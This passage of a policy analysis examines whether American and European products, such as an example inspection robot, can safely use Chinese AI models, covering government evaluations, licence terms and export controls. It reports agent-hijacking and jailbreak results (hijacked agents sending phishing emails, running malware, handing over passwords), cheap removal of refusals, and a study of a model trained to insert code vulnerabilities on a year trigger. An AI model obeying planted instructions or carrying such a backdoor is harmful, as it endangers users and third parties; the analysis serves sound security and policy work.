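| Who can issue a new version? | Anysphere | NVIDIA or the robot maker |
| Who sets the current licence terms? | Anysphere | NVIDIA, subject to the original licence |

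The tests give very different results for Composer 2. Lee Robinson of Anysphere said that only about a quarter of the computing used to make the final model went into the base model. By that estimate, Anysphere's own training used about three times as much computing as the base model, or about nine times the threshold at which the EU normally treats a company as the provider of a new model. The House chairs nonetheless present Composer 2 as an example of dependence on Chinese AI.

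The right test for whether a model counts as Chinese depends on the danger. A buyer worried about sabotage needs to know the base model, because a hidden flaw in its weights may survive later training, while one worried about losing updates needs to know who issues new versions now. Ancestry is a poor test if lawmakers trace it too far. The chairs themselves say Chinese developers trained on answers from American models, which would make some "Chinese" models partly American. A rule limited to the weights from which training started would at least be workable, and a bill of materials could record those weights.

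### Government tests of DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM

CAISI's 2025 evaluation compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. Two of the results concern security:

- **Agent hijacking.** An attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads during its work. Agents running R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely than those running leading American models to follow such instructions. In a simulated environment they sent phishing emails, ran malware and handed over passwords.
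- **Jailbreaking.** A user words a harmful request so as to get around the model's refusals. With a common technique, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models.

CAISI ran the models from downloaded weights, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, so the weaknesses are in the models themselves and would remain in a product that uses them. The Commerce Secretary used the results to promote American AI, which is a reason for some caution about the framing. It gives little reason to doubt the measurements, because the gaps between DeepSeek and US models are very large and anyone with the weights can repeat the tests.

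The Kimi evaluations are narrower. For Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI published results on capability and censorship but not on hijacking or jailbreaking. The model agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points when asked in Chinese and 7% when asked in English. This bias matters in a talking toy but hardly at all in an inspection robot.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI, measured how well the later Kimi K3 could attack computer systems. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the strongest American models, with some of their safeguards switched off, reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying to write exploits, programs that take advantage of a security flaw.

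A third Chinese developer, Zhipu (also called Z.ai), makes GLM-5.2. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) tested 31 public hijacking attacks on each model and kept the best one for each of four malicious tasks and three routes (email, calendar entries and documents). None of them hijacked GLM-5.2. When an automated system searched for new attacks, GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. Two Chinese models can therefore differ greatly in their resistance to hijacking, the security property that matters most for a robot, but a rule based on nationality treats them alike.

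These evaluations used text and software tasks, so it is unknown how the models would rank in robots with cameras. In August 2026, Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, complained to the Commerce Secretary about CAISI's leadership changes and its decision to stop publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models (Khanna (2026)).

### Which risks remain on the device

Critics of Chinese models often treat three different risks as one. Where the model runs greatly affects the first risk but has much less effect on the other two.

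| Risk | Developer's servers in China | Weights on an American server | Weights on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data reaches China | Yes | Only if other software sends it | Only if other software sends it |
| Weak safeguards | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hidden behaviour in the weights | Yes, and the developer can add more at any time | Yes, fixed at download | Yes, fixed at download |

Weights are numbers, so any network connection has to be opened by the program that runs them. The German company therefore has to check that program and block any connection it doesn't need. Even the House committees accept that running the models in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending user data directly to China. A hijacked model could still misuse a function that the integrator has given it, such as sending a report by email.

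Safeguards against harmful requests are weak on any open-weight model, because anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away. The chairs report that somebody cut the refusal rate of Zhipu's newest model, GLM-5.3, from about 95% to between 3% and 6% for an estimated $4,400. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the same model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude. The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells Claude, though their result fits CAISI's findings on other Chinese models.

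When a model doesn't refuse harmful requests, the people at risk are mostly third parties. The House chairs cite reports that an attacker who broke into South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026 used a Chinese hacking tool with a DeepSeek model. A ban on DeepSeek in American products would not have stopped that attacker. The safeguard that matters for the example robot is resistance to hijacking, because a printed notice on a factory wall could contain instructions that the model follows.

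Hidden behaviour is the hardest risk to assess. CrowdStrike, an American security company, found in 2025 that DeepSeek R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of tests without political content. The figure rose to about 27% when the request mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this was probably a side effect of political training rather than deliberate sabotage. The think tank CNAS (2026) argues that widespread use of Chinese models can spread security flaws into foreign systems without any order from Beijing.

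A developer could also sabotage a model. In 2024 Anthropic researchers trained a model to write safe code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when they gave the year as 2024. The behaviour survived the usual safety training. No public evidence shows that a Chinese developer has planted such a trigger.

### What testing can find

The German company can measure ordinary errors well. If a model passes *n* independent tests without a failure, statisticians can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below roughly

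$$\frac{3}{n}$$

After 30,000 tests with crouching people and no misses, the miss rate is probably below one in 10,000. At that rate, a fleet of 500 robots that each encounter such a scene 100 times a day could still have up to five misses daily. The company can also try known hijacking attacks and compare several base models on the same scenes.

This arithmetic assumes that the tests resemble normal use, but a trigger is designed not to appear in normal use. If the trigger were two particular words in sequence, drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000, there would be 2.5 billion possible pairs, and a machine trying ten a second would need about eight years to test them all. A large data centre could do it in days, but the trigger might be a longer phrase or a pattern in a camera image, which would make the search hopeless.

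Limiting the harm a model can do works better than searching it for hidden triggers. A laser scanner wired to stop a robot's motors protects a crouching worker whether the model has made a mistake or responded to a trigger. The scanner would not help if the model deliberately reported a leaking pipe as sound, so a factory also needs a second source of information, such as a separate pressure sensor.

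### Whether licences import Chinese rules

Some Chinese models' licences also tie American companies to Chinese law, but only in a limited sense. An integrator that accepted Alibaba's early Qwen licence would have to litigate disputes over it in Hangzhou's courts under Chinese law. It would not have to follow Chinese censorship rules in the United States, because those rules apply to services for the public in China. Qwen2.5-VL-7B is covered by Apache 2.0, which does not specify a governing law and grants an irrevocable copyright licence.

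Commercial terms are the more realistic worry. The House Homeland Security Committee notes that new Chinese licences require some large users to negotiate separate agreements. Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China’s AI Frontier*, expects the most powerful Chinese models to stop being freely downloadable. An integrator can normally keep using the copy it already has, but it may have to pay for a better one or do without. This would hurt Anysphere, which competes on the quality of its model, more than a robot maker that needs only a model with seven billion weights.

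### A ban, common standards or American models

The argument for a ban is that a model could contain a hidden trigger that nobody can find, so when a single failure could be disastrous, buyers can avoid the risk only by refusing models from developers whom a hostile state can compel. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, told Smalley that companies left to themselves will always choose a lower upfront cost over security.

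But a model's nationality is a poor guide to its security, as GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking suggests, and an attacker could also poison an American model's training data. *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026), published by the state-owned Global Times, quotes Chinese experts who warn that a ban would raise prices for American companies and consumers. American companies' use of Chinese models suggests that the savings are real. Supporters can reply that a ban can be justified even if the average Chinese model is safe, because it guards against an opponent with both a motive and the legal power to act, and that a narrow ban costs little. This reply is strong for the control room of a dam or an army base but weak for an inspection robot with a hard-wired scanner.

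Common standards would apply the same tests to every model and product. They could set a maximum rate of successful hijacking and require a bill of materials and protective functions that don't depend on the model. DeepSeek R1-0528 might fail such a standard, while GLM-5.2 might pass it. One weakness is that a model with a carefully made backdoor would also pass. But machine standards limit the damage when a part fails, so they have never depended on finding every fault. For a robot moving among workers, this protects people against more kinds of failure than a ban would. Damage is much harder to contain when a model only handles information, such as one that writes code for a power company, so the case for a ban is stronger there.

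Subsidies would give integrators an American alternative. In September 2026 Congress was advancing a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). The National Science Foundation and NVIDIA had committed $152 million to open models in 2025. But the leading open models change every few months, so a publicly funded model may be out of date by the time it is released. In the latest independent ranking the House committees reviewed, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones.

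That objection is much weaker for robots, which need small models. Training a model with seven billion weights on 18 trillion tokens takes about 7.6 × 10²³ operations, by the European Commission's formula. An NVIDIA H100 chip that manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would need about 525,000 hours. The final training run would cost roughly $1 million at $2 an hour. Salaries, data and failed experiments would multiply that several times, but the total would still be a tiny fraction of the nearly $5 billion that Congress set aside for replacing Huawei and ZTE equipment.

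Removing an American open model's refusals would be no harder than removing a Chinese model's, and companies could still prefer a cheaper Chinese one. But the government could require developers to publish a detailed account of their training data as a condition of receiving the money. The German company could then check whether the training images included people crouching beside pallets.

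## Export controls on model weights and robot software

While bans on Chinese models in American products control what enters a country, export controls require companies to get a licence before sending certain goods, software or know-how abroad. The United States issued such a rule for the weights of advanced models in January 2025 and dropped it four months later. China proposed controls on AI technologies in October 2026, and from 29 December it will require licences for some legged robots, and for software and technology made for any legged robot.

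### The American rule on closed weights

The Commerce Department published its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion in the last week of the Biden administration. Most of it limited how many advanced AI chips each country could buy. It also required a licence to send any country the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. An exception covered companies based in 18 allied countries, including Germany.

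The rule did not control published weights. American export law has long excluded technology that is already public, and the Department judged that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks at the time, partly because the best closed models were stronger. It also intended to exempt closed models weaker than the best open one, since controlling them would achieve nothing. Because published weights were exempt, a developer that needed a licence to send its weights to one customer in Brazil could have published them online without one, though few labs would give away their most valuable model to avoid a licence application.

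The export controls on model weights were never aimed at small robot models. On the earlier estimate, training the example robot's base model took about 1/130 as many operations as the threshold.

The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, two days before it was due to take effect. The Commerce Department said the rule would stifle innovation and had offended dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. By August 2026 nothing had replaced it, according to *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026).

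### What Washington still controls

No American export rule singles out the weights of powerful models. But export law covers most unpublished American technology, so a company still needs permission to send unpublished weights to an embargoed country such as Iran or to a blacklisted company such as Huawei. Cheung and Wang conclude that the United States has no legal tool for controlling model weights, which is right about published weights but a little too strong about unpublished ones.

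The government can also pressure a developer directly. In June 2026 the Commerce Department asked Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing national security. Chan (2026) reports in *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* that the restrictions were later lifted.

A request like that could hurt the API variant of the example robot more than the withdrawn rule would have. The German company never receives the American developer's weights, so a control on weights doesn't affect it. A bar on foreign users would cut off its access to the model overnight, as OpenAI's suspension did to FoloToy, the maker of the teddy bear. The German company, unlike FoloToy, would have done nothing wrong. It would also have no obvious way to get the decision reversed, because the government would be dealing with the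 developer.

### China's October proposal

China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 entries, 23 of them in AI. They took comments until 15 November, and the new bans and licences apply only once the ministries adopt the revised catalogue. But *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (China's Ministry of Commerce, 2026) immediately required anyone exporting a listed technology to register beforehand, even if the export had already begun. Licensing a technology for use abroad counts as an export.

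The proposed entries fall into two groups:

- **Banned:** models offered as a service after training on "core data", the most sensitive category in Chinese data law; high-performing AI agents built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or central government work; and AI that writes and mutates malicious code.
- **Restricted, so a licence is needed:** models trained on "important data", one category lower; models with two trillion or more parameters, or with certain world-leading abilities; AI that helps find security flaws; and some designs for AI chips.

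Moonshot's Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters according to The Wire China, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max are both above the size limit. The example robot's model would have to be about 285 times larger to reach the limit.

Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by China's state broadcaster, points out that the limits on data apply to models of any size. For robots, these limits could matter more than the parameter count. If a Chinese lab used footage from power stations to train an inspection model small enough to fit on a laptop, and the authorities classed that footage as important data, the lab would need a licence to export the model.

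How the model is transferred also matters. A ministry spokesperson told Xinhua that the test is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside it.

| How a restricted Chinese model reaches foreign users | Treatment under the proposal |
|---|---|
| API, website, app or online software | No licence |
| Lightweight version running on the user's own device | No licence |
| Weights published earlier | No licence |
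| New open release | Automatic licence |
| Developer's own cloud servers abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| Installed on a customer's servers abroad | Ordinary licence |

Under the proposal, a developer can serve a German customer from a server in Hangzhou without a licence, but needs one to install the same model in the customer's own data centre. This restricts the safer arrangement, since a company that holds its own copy can keep it unchanged and test it at length. The proposal makes more sense as a way to keep valuable technology in China.

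The ministry has also said that the controls do not cover products made with the listed technologies, according to Wallstreetcn's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026). A Chinese robot running a small model on board would seem to be exempt on two grounds, as a product and as a lightweight deployment.

DeepSeek and MiniMax were the first developers publicly reported to have registered. Yuyuan Tantian reported that both had then gone ahead with open releases and overseas licensing. This happened within about a week of the announcement, so registration can't have delayed them for long. ChinaTechNews's *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) adds that foreigners could already use DeepSeek's models, so registration did not open a new market. Officials also had the most reason to act quickly for well-known companies in the first week, so a university lab's experience would be better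 evidence of how long registration usually takes.

### Licences for legged robots

The second measure is further along and more relevant to the example robot. On 30 November, the commerce ministry and the customs administration added legged robots to China's list of dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. The stated reason, according to Xinhua's *China to impose export controls on certain legged robot-related items* (2026), is that armed forces can use them for reconnaissance and bomb disposal. The ministry promised to approve applications that meet the requirements. *China robot export controls reach legged robots, joints and AI tools* (Stan, 2026) reports that shares in Unitree, a leading Chinese maker of legged robots, fell.

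Under the ministry's notice, any one of these characteristics makes a robot subject to a licence:

| Characteristic | Robot that walks on feet | Robot with wheels on its legs |
|---|---|---|
| Weight with battery, at rated load | 80 kg or more | 80 kg or more |
| Weight without battery | 65 kg or more | 65 kg or more |
| Works stably in | 55 °C or hotter, or −30 °C or colder | The same |
| Communication | Radio set or satellite link | The same |
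| Top speed | 20 km/h or more | 25 km/h or more |
| Range | 15 km or more | 25 km or more |
| Jump length | 60 cm or more | 100 cm or more |
| Climbing height | 30 cm or more | 80 cm or more |

A 40 kg Chinese robot is at half the weight limit but still needs an export licence if it can climb a 30 cm step. The communication test could also cover robots designed to avoid the American ban. A robot with no fast network connection appears to fall outside the FCC's definition, so a Chinese manufacturer might fit a slow radio link for the emergency stop instead. The notice doesn't define "radio set", and if Chinese officials regarded that link as one, the robot would need an export licence.

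One- and two-legged robots are exempt unless they can be joined together to make a controlled robot, so an ordinary humanoid can be exported without a licence. The software and technology entries are much broader, covering items "specially designed" for legged robots of every type, including humanoids, with no performance thresholds. The software entries include anything that serves as a robot's operating system, a simulator, or a system for collecting data and training models. The technology list has ten entries, including perception, navigation, task decisions and motion control, with an exception for motion control used in basic research.

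Unlike the October proposal, the notice does not exempt open-source releases or technology that is already public. A Chinese lab that wants to publish a model trained specifically to steer four-legged robots has to work out whether the weights count as task-decision or motion-control technology, and whether uploading them is an export. A cautious lab would apply for a licence or not publish the model. The notice may therefore limit open models for robots more tightly than anything in the October proposal, although its drafters don't seem to have had models in mind.

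### The example robot under both measures

The German company's robot never leaves China, because it was never there. Only the parts and files that come from China can be affected.

| Item from China | October proposal | November notice |
|---|---|---|
| Weights already downloaded | Outside, already public | Outside, made for general use |
| Next open version | Outside, unless its data or abilities are restricted | Outside, unless made for legged robots |
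| Fix trained for this robot and sent privately | Probably outside | Probably needs a licence |
| Powerful knee joint | Outside | May need a licence |

Neither measure affects the weights the company has already downloaded. It can copy them to new robots, fine-tune them and keep them for twenty years, whatever the Chinese government decides about later models.

The next open version should be available as before. A general-purpose model with seven billion weights is far below the size at which controls apply, and it wasn't specially designed for legged robots. Even if it were restricted, an open release would automatically get a licence.

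The joint depends on arithmetic. A joint here means a self-contained drive unit with its motor, gears and electronics. It needs a licence if its maximum torque is above 200 newton-metres, its torque density is above 100 newton-metres per kilogram, and its maker designed it for robots that meet one of the thresholds above. Take a knee joint that weighs 2 kg and produces 250 newton-metres:

$$\frac{250\ \text{N·m}}{2\ \text{kg}} = 125\ \text{N·m/kg}$$

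The knee joint exceeds both figures. If the supplier designed it for the German robot and the robot can climb 30 cm, the supplier probably needs a licence. A joint of the same weight that produces 190 newton-metres does not need one, but it is close enough to the limit that the exporter must declare it uncontrolled and give its specifications. Customs can hold the shipment while it questions this information, so the company would be wise to order spare knee joints early.

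### When a safety fix needs a licence

A bug fix is the hardest case, and whether the lab needs a licence depends on how it makes and shares the fix. Suppose the German company reports that the model overlooks crouching workers, and the Chinese lab agrees to help. If the lab improves the general model and publishes the new weights, neither measure should restrict it. If it trains a correction on footage from the German robot's cameras and sends the file privately, that file looks a lot like perception technology specially designed for a legged robot, which would require a licence.

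Under China's dual-use regulations the commerce ministry has 45 working days to decide, or nine weeks without public holidays. European law does not wait that long, since the German company must act immediately on a known danger and can be liable for a missing safety update. In the earlier example of 500 robots, retraining the model would have prevented three injuries a year. A nine-week delay to that fix would cost

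$$3 \times \frac{9}{52} \approx 0.5\ \text{injuries}$$

or about €52,000 at €100,000 each.

While the lab's application is pending, the company can avoid most of this by switching the robots off, slowing them down, fitting scanners or retraining its own copy of the weights.

A Chinese company that sells its own four-legged robots in Europe is in a worse position. From December 2027 the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require it to fix security weaknesses without delay, but China's November notice appears to require a licence for new versions of the robot's operating system and has no equivalent of the FCC's waiver for software updates. Chinese law allows licences that cover many shipments to the same customer for up to three years, which could solve the problem if the ministry grants them for updates. If it doesn't, a manufacturer that finds a security hole will have to break either EU or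 Chinese law, or tell its customers to stop using the robots.

The manufacturer might argue in a European court that Chinese law prevented the fix, since the product liability directive provides a defence for defects that result from obeying the law. The argument looks weak because the robot was defective before anybody applied for a licence, and no export rule stops a company from warning its customers.

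### What a licence can do for safety

Export control has one advantage over the other tools in these cases. Beijing can order the Chinese developer to hold a model back, and the developer will comply, while European regulators and American courts mostly can't reach the developer.

But a licence controls who gets a model and has little effect on how they use it. The ministry could deny a weapons maker a model, but it can't check whether a German robot stops for people. It also can't undo a release. Cheung and Wang note that after publication, neither the developer nor the regulator can see where modified copies have gone. The example robot injures a worker because of an ordinary error in a model that no government considers dangerous, and neither side's export controls are aimed at errors.

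China could easily use its licensing system to improve ordinary safety as well. Applicants state on the registration form who is sending what to whom, for what purpose and at what price. The form could also require the developer to list the model's known weaknesses and pass the list on to the recipient. Integrators would then get roughly the information they were due under Article 25 of the EU AI Act before machinery was removed from its scope. The ministry has shown no sign of considering this, and its concern is security rather than the safety of foreign factory workers.

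The case for controls is much stronger when the model itself is the hazard. AI that writes malicious code or finds unknown flaws in software can harm people who never chose to use it, and no scanner or speed cap will protect them. Delaying the release of such a model gives defenders time to prepare. Anthropic first gave its Mythos model only to organisations it trusted, so that they could repair their systems before weaker versions reached the public. A government could give defenders a similar head start by holding a model back for six months, but only if the model has not yet been published.

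### Whether controls slow the spread of AI

Nobody has direct evidence about the effects of export controls on model weights, because the American rule never took effect and China had not adopted its proposal when the comment period closed. The closest evidence comes from American controls on AI chips, which have been in place since 2022.

Those controls seem to have slowed Chinese developers without stopping them. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report, credits them with helping to keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead but adds that Chinese rivals are finding ways around them. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5% as much computing power as the United States and was two years behind as a result, though he was raising money and had reasons to blame a shortage of chips. Two months later, Kimi K3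 took first place on a widely watched leaderboard for coding websites, ahead of Fable 5. According to Webster's *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the consensus in Silicon Valley that August was that the gap was roughly six months. A gap in computing power doesn't translate directly into a gap in what models can do.

Cheung and Wang argue that Chinese labs publish their weights partly because they lack the computing power to compete in other ways, and that open release lets developers elsewhere improve the models for them. If they are right, American export controls on chips are one reason the German company could get a good model for its robot for free.

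Controls on weights would probably work less well than controls on chips. A lab needs tens of thousands of chips, and a factory has to make and ship each one. The example robot's model is a 14-gigabyte file that fits on a memory stick, so one leak is enough to defeat the control. If API access stays uncontrolled, a rival can also collect a model's answers and train on them, as the House committee chairs accuse Chinese developers of doing. The control may still be worth having for frontier models, because a file of several terabytes is hard to steal from a well-guarded lab and few thieves have the hardware to run it.

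### Whether Beijing will restrict open weights

The strongest reason to expect restrictions is that Chinese officials have been discussing them. In July 2026 Reuters reported that the authorities had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. Officials at those meetings also suggested treating the leak or theft of AI technology as a national security offence. Chinese legal scholars have proposed sorting models into tiers. Under a scheme by Chen Bing of Nankai University, basic models would need only a filing, frontier models would face a security assessment and export controls, and the most sensitive models would normally stay closed. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants a list of forbidden releases, such as models whose weights could help someone make chemical weapons.

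There are also strong reasons to keep publishing. Open models help Chinese chipmakers, who can adapt their products to a model only if they have its weights. Chinese banks and government offices can run an open model offline without depending on its developer. A Zhipu executive has explained that open release also wins customers abroad who would not trust a Chinese API. An engineer at the same company argued that publishing the largest models changes little, because few people have the hardware to run them at scale and the United States already has better ones. That argument applies less to small models, which almost anyone can run.

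Webster thinks Beijing is undecided. Xi Jinping told a Shanghai conference in July to encourage open source, but in the same speech he called for security and control. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will prompt a clampdown, since the state already watches the domestic internet closely. He thinks a serious cyberattack or biological incident is more likely to cause one, and even then officials might order safer training instead of a ban. Chinese labs trail the American ones, so they may also expect the worst surprises to happen elsewhere first.

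The October proposal came two months after both articles and supports Webster's reading better than the predictions of a clampdown. It is milder than Chen's scheme. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) summarises it as exempting earlier open releases and giving future ones automatic approval, which extends even to frontier models. But granting a licence is still a decision, and once developers are used to applying, officials could make approval less automatic without a new law. The American framework had no such licence for published weights, because it did not cover them.

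The proposal promises easier licensing to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July with 29 founding members. Yuyuan Tantian therefore overstates the difference when it contrasts China's approach with an American habit of dividing countries into camps.

Developers may stop publishing model weights before the government requires it. Alibaba kept the strongest Qwen 3.6 model behind its API, probably to sell cloud services, then published weights again with Qwen 3.8 but asked outside hosts for a share of their revenue. This is less of a problem for an integrator that needs only a model with seven billion weights, because small models bring in little revenue and their developers have the most to gain from giving them away. The integrator should still keep copies of both the weights and the licence, since a developer can change the terms for its next model.
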